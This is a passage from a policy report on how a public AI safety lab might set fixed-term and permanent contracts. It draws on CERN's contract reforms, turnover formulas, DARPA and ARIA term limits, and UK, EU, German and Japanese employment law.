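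Before August 2009, CERN normally considered every staff member for an indefinite contract during their fourth year on a limited-duration one. Managers proposed the current approach in CERN's *Staff Rules & Regulations 11th Edition Proposed amendments to Chapter II* (2009), arguing that it would be simpler, more flexible and help CERN keep its best people. In a notice to employees, CERN (2009) promised to open posts at least twice a year and let people apply to any department, but by 2012 it held only one round a year.

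Under the old system, managers considered everyone for a permanent contract, judging each person on almost four years of work, though they could refuse. Now a department must first get permission to open a permanent post, and managers choose the best of several candidates. This lets CERN put its permanent contracts where it most needs them, and it gives someone in a shrinking team a chance to move. But an excellent employee may never see a suitable vacancy. Staff have taken disputes over these contracts to an international tribunal.

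The old approach suits a lab that can afford to keep everyone who meets its standard. If the number of permanent posts is fixed, competition for them is hard to avoid, but the lab could still promise each person a formal discussion of their prospects well before their contract ends.

### From a five-year limit to eight years

Until 2009, a limited-duration contract initially lasted up to four years. CERN could extend it to six, or in exceptional cases to nine for work needed to complete the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its largest machine, or a similar project. The 2009 reform set a maximum of five years with no extensions, except for senior managers appointed by the Council, which represents the member states. Management argued that five years instead of four would give CERN a better return on its investment and staff more stability. It also wanted contracts to be more uniform.

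The flat limit lasted less than six years. CERN reviewed the policy in 2014, after the LHC had completed one full cycle of operation and shutdown. CERN's *Staff Contract Policy* gives five reasons for relaxing the limit.

The first is that CERN put a lot of time and effort into training new staff in many key areas, and a longer contract would give it more years of work in return.

The five-year limit also suited the work badly. The LHC runs for several years and then shuts down for a long period of maintenance and upgrades, in a cycle that took about five years. Someone who learned a job in one shutdown might therefore be gone before the next. The reviewers criticised the "one size fits all" limit, whose uniformity management had presented as an advantage five years earlier, and thought that some rotating posts should be shorter than five years and others longer.

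Recruitment suffered too, because poor career prospects were a significant reason people turned down job offers from CERN. The reviewers expected longer contracts to appeal especially to experienced mid-career people, who presumably had more to give up by moving.

The fourth reason for longer temporary contracts was to keep scarce experts when CERN could offer few new permanent posts. It had promised its member states to hold the number of indefinite contracts at a certain level, and few permanent staff were due to retire. This reason had little to do with how long a job takes to learn.

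Finally, each new employee brought fixed costs for recruitment, relocation and the payment at the end of the contract. An extension spread those costs over more years.

A first contract can still last no more than five years, but since 31 March 2015 CERN has been able to extend it to a total of eight. Extensions aren't automatic, and CERN expected to grant only a few in the first year. It granted more in 2016 than in 2015, according to Vizkelety (2017), *Report by the Vice-Chair of TREF*, the forum where CERN and its member states discuss employment conditions. The split between limited-duration and indefinite contracts stayed at 30 to 70, so the longer limit hadn't led to more permanent posts.

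The length of CERN's initial contracts now varies by post. In August 2025 CERN was advertising two jobs in open science, which involves making research freely available. *Open Science & EU Project Support Officer (IT-CA-OSI-2025-157-LD)* (2025) offered a two-year contract, and *Open Science Manager (RCS-SIS-OS-2025-154-LD)* (2025) offered a five-year one.

CERN tried a short, uniform limit and gave it up, which is useful evidence against such a limit. Its experience is weaker evidence for an eight-year maximum, because CERN's summary of the review doesn't include the number of trained people lost or job offers that failed, and because the new maximum was partly a way around the cap on permanent contracts. A lab without such a cap might have made more posts permanent and kept the rest at five years.

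### How many people get to stay

From 2007 to 2012, CERN recruited 905 staff and awarded 560 indefinite contracts, according to figures in *Excellence*. Over the same period, 547 people with indefinite contracts retired, so new awards roughly matched retirements overall, though not in each year. CERN awarded only 45 indefinite contracts in 2008 but 168 in 2010, after it had hired many former employees of its contractors.

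Someone's chances of getting an indefinite contract depended a lot on when they joined. In most years since about 2001, more than 60% of staff on limited-duration contracts had obtained one. In 2012, management told the member states to expect about 40% in future. The Staff Association thought even this was optimistic. It calculated that, with about 40 retirements a year and a promise to keep indefinite contracts at around 1,750, fewer than 30% of the people whose contracts were about to end could stay.

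Those odds are still much better than an outsider's chance of getting into CERN. In 2025, more than 21,000 people applied for staff vacancies, and CERN interviewed 720 and hired 218. The graduate programme had over 18,000 applicants, and 482 graduates joined. Like EMBL, CERN attracts so many applicants that it can fill its posts despite offering uncertain prospects, which a safety lab may not be able to do.

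### The dispute over quotas

In 2012, the CERN Staff Association objected more to the numerical limits on permanent contracts than to temporary contracts themselves. Besides the 40% conversion rate, management wanted to keep the share of staff on indefinite contracts below 75% and stay within a ceiling on total staff. The Association argued that these limits gave managers an easy excuse not to open a post, even for someone whose work was entirely satisfactory. It had intervened for people who had worked at CERN for decades, were nearly 50 or older, and had little prospect of finding another job. About 500 employees came to meetings where it discussed the shortage of permanent posts, according to the CERN Staff Association's *Public Staff Meetings*.

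Some member states wanted such limits because they paid for CERN and expected trained people to come home. The Association replied that around 500 fellows already did so and should be included in the calculation. Counting them would have reduced the permanent share to about 60%. The Association's point is fair, and a safety lab could avoid this argument by stating from the start whether its turnover target covers trainees.

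Management was also under pressure from the member states. In 2011 the director-general, Rolf Heuer, told them that the ceiling on staff numbers was harming CERN's scientific performance. He won permission to move up to 5% of the materials and personnel budgets from one to the other for projects of limited duration. CERN used this flexibility to hire extra engineers and technicians for the first long shutdown. When some member states worried about the rising cost, management assured them that the increase was temporary and that the number of indefinite contracts would not rise. The new recruits could also apply for permanent posts, so more people competed for the same number of places.

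The Association also disputed the idea that permanent staff cost more. It measured costs in multiples of an employee's salary in their fifth year. Someone who stayed five years cost 6.0 salaries, including a senior colleague's coaching time, the end-of-contract payment and average unemployment benefit. Training, preparing for the review board and looking for another job took up part of the five years, leaving 4.2 years of useful work at a cost of 1.43 salaries for each. Someone who stayed 35 years cost 42.6 salaries and did 34.5 years of useful work, at a cost of 1.24 salaries for each.

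The calculation assumes that permanent staff need no further training after roughly their first five months, and that CERN will still need their work decades later. Neither assumption is safe in AI. Most of the saving also comes well before the end of a career. On the Association's assumptions, an eight-year employee would cost about 1.28 salaries per useful year, so the 2015 extension could provide most of the saving without a permanent commitment.

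The Association proposed instead to label each post as short-term or long-term before hiring. People in long-term posts would start with a three-year contract and could apply for an indefinite one from their second year. The great majority of those who did well would stay. Short-term posts would last at most three years and never become permanent, though the people in them could apply for long-term vacancies.

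Classifying each post as temporary or permanent from the start would be kinder to staff, who could decide early whether to buy a house or look for another job. But managers would have to predict which work will last. CERN can do this fairly well for a machine that runs for decades, and a safety lab could do it for its security team. It would be much harder to do for a job testing a type of model that may be obsolete in two years.

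The 2015 reform did not end the dispute. The CERN Staff Association (2021) still described contract and career policies as "dissuasive" and objected that a planned revision of the graduate programme would make fellows' contracts worse. Permanent staff may also find it easier to ask for help. According to CERN's *TREF Chair's report to FC June 2026* (2026), people with indefinite contracts were among the most frequent visitors in 2025 to the ombud, who helps with problems at work. They may have more problems because they have been there longer. But people who need a good reference or a favourable review may also hesitate to complain, which would be dangerous in a lab that relies on its staff to report alarming results.

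### What people gain from their time at CERN

CERN keeps in touch with former personnel through an alumni network, which had over 10,000 members in 2024, more than 7,800 of whom had left CERN. As of October 2025, 26% of members worked in research or education, according to Rosemberg and colleagues. Another 23% worked in computer hardware, software and services, 4% in banking and finance, and 2% in government and international affairs.

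These figures give a rough idea of where people go, but they don't record what happens to a typical fellow. Membership is voluntary, and the figures include some people who still work at CERN. They also combine former students, fellows, staff and visiting scientists, so they don't show what became of people who wanted an indefinite contract and didn't get one.

In July 2025 CERN emailed a survey to 10,394 members of the network, and 982 replied, or about 9%. Of these, 95% said that CERN had helped their career, and 42% described its influence as significant or fundamental. As with EMBL's survey, the replies probably lean towards satisfied people. CERN reported that some former personnel felt distant from the network, and that people's attitude to it often reflected their experience of the laboratory. CERN Courier similarly reported that most respondents to an earlier careers survey were positive,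 but that they weren't representative of everyone at CERN, and that support for people who chose to leave CERN and particle physics needed to improve.

The pay benefit seems modest. The 2025 survey asked people to compare their salary with that of peers who had a similar education but no experience of CERN. The 437 who answered put their own pay 4% higher on average. They were guessing what they would have earned without CERN, but earlier estimates made by other methods, which Rosemberg and colleagues cite, are not wildly different, at between 5% and 13%. One of these comes from a statistical study by Delugas and colleagues (2025), which found that early-career researchers earned 7% more after an average of 3.4 years of training at CERN.

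The skills people used later were mostly general. In the survey, 80% said they had made great use of their experience working in multicultural teams, but only 32% said this about concepts from particle physics. Few banks or software companies have a use for particle physics, whereas a frontier company would have direct use for a safety tester's knowledge, so the tester could expect a bigger rise in pay.

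### A test for permanent posts

CERN's experience suggests four questions to ask about each post.

The longer training takes, the less of a fixed-term contract an employee spends fully productive. By the Staff Association's figures, employees also spend nearly five months preparing an application and looking for their next job. With six months of training, an employee on a five-year contract is fully productive for 82% of it. With two years of training, the share falls to 52%, and extending the limit to eight years raises it only to 70%. As a starting point, a founder could count training as long if it takes more than a quarter of the contract limit.

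At CERN, equipment and datasets often outlast the time limit on fixed-term contracts. In a safety lab, the secure computers and the archive of tests and results could long outlast the models. The people who maintain the computers and archive are the closest equivalent to CERN's engineers.

The 2014 reviewers were especially keen to keep people in fields where CERN had trouble recruiting. A lab can estimate how hard it would be to find a replacement from how long the post took to fill before and how many good candidates it had to turn away.

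Most mistakes newcomers make in research waste time, but a mistake in protecting an unreleased model could let someone steal it. A poorly designed test for biological weapons risks could lead the lab to call a dangerous model safe.

A single yes doesn't justify a permanent post, because there is usually a cheaper remedy. The lab can set a longer limit for jobs that take long to learn, keep good records for equipment that lasts, pay more for scarce skills and have a second person check dangerous work. These remedies work less well when the problems coincide. It is hard to arrange a second check, for example, if hardly anyone else understands the work. A reasonable rule would be to make a post permanent if at least two answers are yes. The answers in this table are rough judgments about typical posts in a safety lab:

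| Post | Long training? | Long-lived equipment or data? | Hard to replace? | Serious harm from a mistake? | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer for unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indefinite |
| Curator of tests and past results | Yes | Yes | No | No | Indefinite |
| Specialist in biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | Indefinite |
| Researcher who designs new tests | No | No | Sometimes | No | Fixed-term |
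| Graduate engineer | No | No | No | Not if supervised | Fellowship |

The test applies to posts, so the lab still has to decide whether a particular person should get a permanent one. It can start everyone on a fixed-term contract, as CERN does, but it should tell recruits which posts can become permanent. It also needs to repeat the test every few years, since a specialist whose skills are scarce today may be easy to replace later.

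An indefinite contract doesn't stop anyone from resigning, so the lab may have to pay more for these posts as well.

A new lab should also avoid filling all its permanent posts at once. At CERN in 2013, about 40 retirements were expected each year, little more than 2% of the permanent staff. A safety lab whose first permanent staff were in their thirties would have almost no retirements for 25 years. If few of them resigned, people who joined later would have little chance of getting a permanent post, however good they were. The founders could prevent this by holding back some permanent posts for the first several years and opening a few each year.

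## Setting the length of the limit: the arithmetic of turnover

After deciding which posts are temporary, founders have to choose how many years people may stay. Turnover depends on resignations as well as this limit, because many people resign before they reach it. Four short formulas combine resignations with departures at the limit.

### From a limit to a leaving rate

Call the limit L, in years, and the yearly resignation rate q. A rate of 0.15 means that a lab with a constant staff of 100 loses 15 people a year to resignation. The formulas rest on four assumptions:

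- The lab stays the same size and replaces each leaver at once.
- People are equally likely to resign at any point, however long they have been there.
- Everyone who reaches the limit leaves.
- The lab has worked this way for longer than L years and has hired steadily.

Start with a group of recruits who join together. The same proportion of those who remain resigns in each period, so the group shrinks the way a radioactive sample decays. After t years the share still at the lab is e^(−qt), where e is about 2.718. With q at 0.15, 86% remain after one year and 47% after five. The rest follows from this:

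1. **Share who reach the limit: e^(−qL).** This is the share still there after L years.
2. **Mean stay: (1−e^(−qL))/q.** Everyone who doesn't reach the limit resigns, so each recruit accounts for 1−e^(−qL) resignations on average. The lab has q resignations for every person-year of work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the years that an average recruit works. For a nine-year limit that is 0.74/0.15, or 4.9 years.
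3. **Share of staff who leave each year: q/(1−e^(−qL)).** This is the inverse of the mean stay. A lab with 100 posts needs 100 person-years of work a year. If each recruit supplies 4.9, the lab must hire about 20 people a year, and the same number leave.
4. **Share of staff still learning the job: (1−e^(−qr))/(1−e^(−qL)).** Here r is the learning period in years. The second formula, with r in place of L, gives the average time a recruit spends learning. Dividing that by the mean stay gives the share, and q cancels out.

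Six months is a reasonable first guess for r. CERN's staff association assumed about five months. Fisher (2021), in *Serving as a DARPA PM*, describes an initial period of one to six months in which new programme managers at DARPA learn its culture and meet the relevant people. The 15% resignation rate is only an illustration, and a lab should replace it with its own figure or that of a similar institute. With these two values, the results are:

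| Limit | Mean stay | Staff who leave each year | Recruits who reach the limit | Staff still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 41% | 64% | 20% |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 28% | 47% | 14% |
| 9 years | 4.9 years | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| None | 6.7 years | 15% | n/a | 7% |

The 20% leaving rate for a nine-year limit matches the rate EMBL reports, but this may be a coincidence, since EMBL's figure probably includes students. Extra years make less difference as the limit gets longer. Raising the limit from three years to five cuts the leaving rate by 13 percentage points, while raising it from five to nine cuts it by only eight. An extension like CERN's, from five years to eight, would reduce the rate from 28% to 21%.

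Some of the assumptions don't hold in real labs. Suppose that under a five-year limit people become twice as likely to resign in their last two years. The leaving rate would rise only from 28% to 30%, but the lab would have less warning of departures, because the share of recruits who reach the limit would drop from 47% to 35%.

The assumption of steady hiring also fails for a new lab. If it recruits 100 people in its first year under a nine-year limit, about 26 of them will reach the limit together nine years later. The founders can avoid this by spreading out the first hires or giving the first group limits of different lengths.

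### A lab of 200 people

Most labs will have several kinds of contract. A lab might have 60 fellows who can stay for up to three years, 100 staff who can stay for up to nine, and 40 permanent staff. In this example, all three groups have a 15% resignation rate and take six months to learn their jobs.

| Group | People | Leave each year | Of these, leave at the limit | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
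| Fellows | 60 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Nine-year staff | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Permanent staff | 40 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole lab | 200 | 51 | 21 | 25 |

This lab has to fill about one vacancy a week. Fellows are less than a third of its people but make up almost half of departures, so the number of fellowships affects the hiring workload more than the limit for staff does. Fellows who move into staff posts would reduce that workload, because each one fills a vacancy that would otherwise need an outsider. They also already know the lab.

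Thirty of the 51 leavers resign, and would do so without any limit. The nine-year limit accounts for only five departures a year, but those five people have nine years' experience each. Without the limit, such people would accumulate, and eventually about 26 of the 100 staff, rather than none, would have worked there for more than nine years. Founders should therefore look at the mix of experience as well as the leaving rate.

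### Resignations and learning time

The resignation rate is the hardest number to know in advance, and it has a large effect. The table gives the share of staff who leave each year at three different rates:

| Limit | 5% resignation rate | 15% resignation rate | 30% resignation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 36% | 41% | 51% |
| 5 years | 23% | 28% | 39% |
| 9 years | 14% | 20% | 32% |
| None | 5% | 15% | 30% |

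In the 200-person lab, about 37 people a year would leave at the lowest rate and 74 at the highest. If few people resign, a nine-year limit nearly triples turnover, from 5% to 14%. If many do, it adds only two percentage points, because 7% of recruits stay long enough to reach it. A lab that already loses 30% of its staff a year will bring in hardly any extra people by adopting a nine-year limit, and won't keep many more by abolishing one. It would do better to find out why people resign.

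An average resignation rate can hide important differences between recruits. Suppose half of them have a 5% resignation rate and half have a 30% rate, perhaps because frontier companies want their skills. Under a nine-year limit, 64% of the first group and 7% of the second reach the end, so nine in ten of the people the limit forces out come from the group less inclined to leave. The lab loses its most sought-after specialists early with or without the limit, and the limit then removes colleagues who could have provided continuity.

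The learning period largely determines how many experienced people the lab has at any time, though it has no effect on how many leave. If jobs take six months to learn, 25 of the 200 people are still learning. If they take a year, the number is 47, and if they take two years, it is 88. Raising the resignation rate from 5% to 30% increases the number still learning only from 18 to 35. Better training and documentation may therefore do more for a lab's competence than a longer limit. If a job takes two years to learn, 72% of the people on three-year fellowships are still learning it.

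### The case for some turnover

The arithmetic includes newcomers only as people who need training. The best-known argument that an organisation can have too few of them is in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by James March, a management scholar at Stanford. March used a computer to simulate an organisation of 50 people and a world of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation also has a "code", which represents its rules and accepted wisdom and starts blank.

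In each period, wherever a person disagrees with the code, they switch to its position with a fixed probability, called the socialisation rate. The code also moves towards the majority view among people who are right about more facts than it is. Nobody can observe the facts directly. March ran each version of the simulation 80 times.

If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with the same beliefs as the code, including its mistakes. Learning then stops, because the code can improve only by taking in different beliefs from members. March gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with newcomers who held random beliefs. After 20 periods, moderate turnover made the code more accurate if the socialisation rate was high, meaning that people adopted the code's beliefs quickly, but turnover made it less accurate if the rate was low, because the organisation was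 already varied enough and wasn't making good use of what its members knew.

On average, the newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, and higher turnover consistently lowered the average person's knowledge. The code still improved because some newcomers happened to be right where everyone else was wrong, while the old-timers' knowledge was mostly in the code already.

March also gave each fact about the world a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate. This is the most relevant result for AI, where a lab could easily keep using a test that no longer measures anything useful.

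However, the 10% can't serve as a target, because March's periods don't correspond to years. At these settings the average person stays for ten periods and a fact lasts for 50. If a period were six months, people would stay for five years and a fact would hold for 25, which is much too stable for AI. The model also leaves out experiments, the main way researchers correct their mistakes, and assumes that newcomers are a random sample. March warned that recruits who already think like the organisation would bring much less benefit, so a safety lab that hired mainly from two or three frontier companies might have high turnover and still gain few new ideas.

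Later simulations support modest turnover but don't settle how much. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, built on March's program and let people experiment for themselves. Low turnover helped and offset some of the harm from fast socialisation, but experimentation also helped greatly as long as it wasn't excessive. A lab could therefore get some of the variety it needs by giving existing staff time to try unconventional tests. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let people learn directly from each other and included knowledge that nobody can write down. They report that their results both extend and qualify March's conclusions.

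*Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) found that March's published description differs from the program that produced his results. It recommends rebuilding a model from its description before consulting the code. Rodan started from March's code, so his results are not an independent check on March's. All of this work is simulation, and none of it measures what happened to a real laboratory when its turnover changed.

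March also noticed that, in a changing world, each person benefits from having a permanent job in an organisation where other people come and go. He therefore expected individuals to seek tenure for themselves while restricting it for others. Staff are likely to notice if founders set a time limit and exempt themselves from it.

### Programme managers at DARPA and ARIA

DARPA has used short terms for decades. Its programme managers choose a research goal, select outside teams to pursue it and supervise them closely. According to Fisher, who ran a DARPA programme from 2011 to 2014, the managers can stay for at most six years and have the end date printed on their badges. DARPA's *Program Managers* puts the typical stay at under five years.

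In a report on its own culture, DARPA (2016) called short tenure probably the most important contributor to its continuing innovation. Its managers said that a deadline makes people hurry, newcomers bring ideas, and people who don't expect a career at the agency are more willing to risk failure. They also said that new managers feel free to cut parts of a programme that they didn't start. Fisher adds that nobody stays long enough to build an empire, though the agency is "always hiring".

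One office director estimated that a quarter of the staff concerned left each year. The formula gives the same result for a six-year limit if 15% of people leave each year before reaching it. This is a weak test, since other combinations of limit and early departure rate also give 25%, but the numbers are consistent with a mean stay of four years. DARPA has about 120 programme managers and technical leaders, so at that rate it would have to replace about 30 a year.

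Short terms may well have helped DARPA play its leading part in creating the internet and stealth aircraft, but nobody can say how much. The agency also has a large budget, gives its managers unusual freedom and can stop funding a project quickly. The 2016 report relies on interviews with people who worked there, and there is no similar agency with permanent managers to compare DARPA with.

Fisher's own programme, HACMS, shows that good work can survive a manager's departure. It cost $80 million and lasted four and a half years, and she managed the first half. It aimed to use mathematical proof to build software that is very hard to hack. In 2017, after she had left, professional hackers attacked a helicopter in flight, starting with access to part of its mission computer, and failed to disrupt it. The researchers who built the software worked for outside teams, so most of the technical knowledge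 didn't leave with Fisher.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created along similar lines, appointed Fisher as its chief executive in February 2026. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA also limits some junior posts and has advertised two-year contracts for "frontier specialists".

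ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) gives a turnover rate of 17.3%, up from 7.5% the year before. Both figures include people whose fixed-term contracts or secondments ended. The rate will probably keep rising, because ARIA grew from 53 people to 86 during the year and many of its staff have not had time to reach a limit. In March 2026 it had the equivalent of about 39 full-time permanent staff and 30 on fixed terms. If 15% of staff resigned each year and these headcounts stayed constant, 21% of the two groups combined would leave each year with a five-year limit on fixed-term staff, and 27% with a three-year limit.

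It is too early to judge ARIA's results because most of the work is still under way. By March 2026 it had approved 15 programmes, and it supports more than 200 research teams. Its best-documented handover is in Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurance for AI systems. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led it for almost three years before passing it to Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape it from the start. ARIA presents the change as fresh leadership, but in James March's terms, a successor who already knows the programme well brings less variety than an outsider would, in exchange for a smoother transition.

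The programme also shifted towards using mathematical proof in cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA had announced this by November 2025, apparently while Dalrymple was still in charge. Other changes didn't depend on staff leaving either. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told MPs about a programme director who decided within six months that two projects were not what they had seemed. ARIA moved to close both. Regular reviews and the power to stop funding made this possible, and a lab with permanent staff could have both.

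At the same hearing, the MP Allison Gardner worried that a difficult experiment might barely be working after three years, when researchers would have to start looking for new money. Gur replied that a follow-on programme could continue promising work. That helps the research teams, but it doesn't give a programme director more time to see an idea through.

A safety lab can't simply adopt these terms for its testers. DARPA and ARIA rotate the people who direct research, while outside teams do most of the technical work and can carry on afterwards. A lab that does its own testing would lose technical knowledge as well as a manager when a term ended. Some knowledge is hard to recover even at DARPA, which warns in its online archive of finished programmes that former managers "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". A safety lab's closest match to the staff who rotate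 at DARPA and ARIA would be its heads of research programmes, provided the people under them stay longer.

DARPA can also tolerate more mistakes than a safety lab. March's 1991 paper also shows that variable performance helps an organisation trying to come first among many competitors, but harms one trying not to come last. DARPA is the first kind, because one stealth aircraft makes up for many failed projects. A lab that decides whether a model is safe to release is closer to the second, because a brilliant new test doesn't make up for missing a dangerous ability that an experienced colleague would have recognised.

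### How a fast-moving field changes the answer

In a fast-moving field, some of the knowledge that departing staff take with them would soon have been out of date anyway. DARPA argues in its 2016 report that old knowledge can also do harm. People who remember that something didn't work may block it after new tools have made it possible, as happened with stealth aircraft. An AI tester who remembers that models could not carry out a certain kind of attack may be wrong to assume the same a year later.

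But a service limit is a slow way to keep knowledge current. With a 15% annual resignation rate, the average employee joined 3.5 years ago under a nine-year limit and 1.4 years ago under a three-year one. Even 1.4 years is a long time in AI, so staff have to keep learning whatever the length of their contracts. With no limit, about 14% of staff would still be in their first year, which might provide enough newcomers if the lab recruits from varied backgrounds and listens to them.

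Some kinds of knowledge also go out of date faster than others. Knowing how to get the best performance out of a particular model may be obsolete within months, but knowing how to tell a real result from a faulty test, or how to keep an unreleased model secure, stays useful for much longer and often takes longer to learn. Gur argued for short cycles because parts of a programme's reasoning would probably be out of date after three to five years. Like Janelia's limit on research areas, this is a reason to end programmes, but the lab may need the same people for the next one.

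A public AI safety lab therefore has little reason to set a limit much below nine years for most technical staff, and it may not need one at all if resignations are already high. Three-year terms make more sense for fellows, who come to be trained, and three-to-five-year terms for people who choose the research agenda. From the first day, the lab should record resignations separately from expired contracts and track how long recruits take to work independently. After two or three years, it could use its own numbers in the formulas, well before anyone reaches a nine-year limit.

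## Making a time limit lawful and fair to staff

A lab's legal form determines whether it can enforce a nine-year limit, or any other. An intergovernmental body such as CERN or EMBL writes its own staff rules, but a government institute must follow national employment law, which often gives people a claim to a permanent job after several years on temporary contracts. EMBL can therefore apply its limit to a database curator near Cambridge, while a government lab in London could not count on doing the same.

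### Labs that write their own rules

States that set up an international organisation usually give it immunity from national courts, so its staff take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal. The tribunal applies the organisation's own rules and general principles of law. CERN and EMBL use the tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

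In February 2009 this tribunal upheld CERN's contract policy in two judgments. A year later it ruled for an employee who had raised essentially the same problems. According to the CERN Staff Association's *Tu patere legem quam ipse fecisti*, managers had told him they would consider him for six long-term posts but considered him for only one. The tribunal applied the principle in the Latin title, that an authority must obey its own rules until it changes them. It quashed the director-general's decision and awarded compensation but did not give him his job back.

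None of these cases overturned the time limit itself, and CERN lost because of how it had handled one application. FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations, lists in its *ILOAT 107th Session Case Review Table* a judgment that even the ILO had broken its own circular against the abuse of short-term contracts. Fauth (2009), in *ILOAT Update*, reports a case of unequal treatment in promotion at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a seven-year limit. Fauth's client, who had two years left, applied to head a section in his own department, and the agency appointed someone else without interviewing him.

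An employer may also be unable to enforce a vague limit. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, hired six finance assistants in 2008 and warned applicants that they could work there for no more than five years in total. In 2013 it advertised for people to do similar or identical work. Five of the six applied, and it rejected them because their five years were nearly over. The Council's Administrative Tribunal annulled that decision in *Clelia Cucchetti Rondanini and others v. Secretary General*. Under the 2008 rules, the assistants could reasonably have believed that the limit applied only to that post and that they could compete for another. The Council had clarified the rule in 2010, but it could not apply the new wording to people it had already hired.

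An organisation can't disguise a long job as a series of short ones. FICSA's *ILOAT and Rights of Long Serving Short Term Staff* (2012) describes a 1986 judgment about someone who had worked more than eleven years on short contracts. The ILO tribunal called the division into separate periods fictitious and agreed to hear the case, although the person was not formally on the staff.

An intergovernmental AI safety lab should therefore settle the details of its time limit before it hires anyone. It should state whether someone who reaches the limit can apply for a different post, and use the same wording in the job advertisement, the contract and every renewal. If the lab later shortens the limit, it should apply the change only to new recruits. Managers should also not promise things they won't do, such as considering someone for six posts.

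### Labs under national or EU law

The EU's 1999 directive on fixed-term work sets a minimum standard. Member states must prevent the abuse of successive fixed-term contracts in at least one of three ways: requiring an objective reason for renewals, capping the contracts' total length, or capping the number of renewals. The directive does not limit the length of a first contract, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that employers may not keep renewing temporary contracts to meet a permanent need. A lab that expects to test models every year has a permanent need for testers. It would therefore have to show why particular posts should rotate, and training is a more convincing reason than a general preference for new staff.

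Britain kept its version of these rules after leaving the EU. Under its 2002 regulations, staff become permanent after four years on successive fixed-term contracts, unless the employer had objective grounds for using another fixed term at the last renewal. Employers and unions can agree on a different maximum. The regulations cover civil servants, so they would apply to the UK AI Security Institute.

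The closest British precedent is *Duncombe* (2011). The government employed British teachers and sent them to the European Schools, which mainly educate the children of EU officials. The schools' international board limited these secondments to nine years. When their time ran out, some teachers argued that they had become permanent employees. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the government had to justify only its use of the latest contract and that the nine-year rule was a good enough reason. The court also noted that the law does not prevent an employer from using a single fixed-term contract.

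This is of limited help to a safety lab, because the British government was following a limit that an international board had set. A lab that cited its own nine-year rule as the justification would have a weaker case. A single five-year contract would be legally safer than a two-year contract renewed for three more, though the lab would have to commit to someone before seeing much of their work. A probation period would reduce that risk.

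British law also treats the end of a fixed-term contract as a dismissal, which employees with enough service can challenge as unfair. The required service is due to fall from two years to six months in January 2027. The lab would need a fair reason and a fair procedure. It could not call the departure a redundancy if it hired someone else for the same work, so it would owe no statutory redundancy pay. Staff who leave under deliberate turnover could therefore be worse off than staff made redundant, unless the lab pays them separately.

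A lab run by the EU would follow the EU's own staff rules. An EU agency can give a temporary agent, one of its main types of employee, two fixed-term contracts, but any further renewal must be indefinite. Contract agents at agencies, who are usually less senior, can have two contracts of up to five years each. The Commission, which houses the European AI Office, can employ contract agents on non-permanent work for at most six years.

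The EU General Court's *European Medicines Agency v David Drakeford* (2015) suggests that a promotion does not restart the count of renewals. Drakeford had worked in the medicines agency's IT department for 16 years when the agency let his contract lapse. The agency argued that his 2003 contract as head of the department was a new one, which it had renewed only once. A lower tribunal annulled the agency's decision. On appeal, the General Court accepted that separate contracts can count together if they continue the original employment. But it held, contrary to the lower tribunal, that the rule is meant to stop agencies from misusing fixed-term contracts, not to guarantee stable jobs. An agency can still dismiss someone on an indefinite contract for a lawful reason, so making people permanent is less of a commitment than managers may fear.

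Germany has a special law for academic staff, reformed in 2016, that lets universities and publicly funded research institutes employ people on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before a doctorate and six years after it, if the work contributes to their academic training. In medicine, the limit after the doctorate is nine years, and parents can get two extra years for each child. Institutes can also link contracts to externally funded projects. In 2024 the government proposed shortening the period after the doctorate.

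Technicians and security engineers would generally come under Germany's ordinary employment law, which allows only two years of fixed-term employment without a specific reason. A German safety lab could therefore rotate its young researchers but would find it hard to avoid permanent contracts for these staff. CERN chose a similar division.

The table shows how a nine-year limit for most staff, like EMBL's, would fare in each setting. It includes Japan, where a similar rule caused a national dispute.

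| Legal setting | Main rule | Could the lab use a nine-year limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental body | Its own staff rules | Yes, if it states the limit clearly and follows its own procedure |
| UK government department | Permanent after four years of successive contracts, unless justified | Only with a single long contract, a good justification or a collective agreement |
| EU agency | Indefinite after two fixed-term contracts | Yes, for example with a five-year contract and a four-year renewal |
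| European Commission, contract agents in non-permanent work | At most six years | No |
| German public research institute | Six years before a doctorate and six after, for training | For some researchers, but rarely for technical and administrative staff |
| Japanese research institute | Right to a permanent contract after ten years for researchers, five for most others | For researchers, but not for most administrators |

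### Japan's ten-year rule

Over about three decades, Japan expanded public research without adding many permanent government employees. According to The Scientist's *Many Japanese Scientists’ Jobs at Risk from Labor Law Loophole*, institutes instead hired many scientists on fixed-term contracts with lower pay and fewer benefits. A law that took effect in April 2013 gave workers the right to request a permanent contract after five years. The government later extended the wait to ten years for many researchers, so the first of them would qualify in spring 2023.

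The extension gave institutes time to plan, but also a date by which to end people's contracts. Some institutions offered everyone a permanent contract, according to the Science Council of Japan (2022). Others let contracts lapse, and in September The Japan Times (2022) reported many such cases at national universities and public institutes, including that of a research assistant at Kyushu University.

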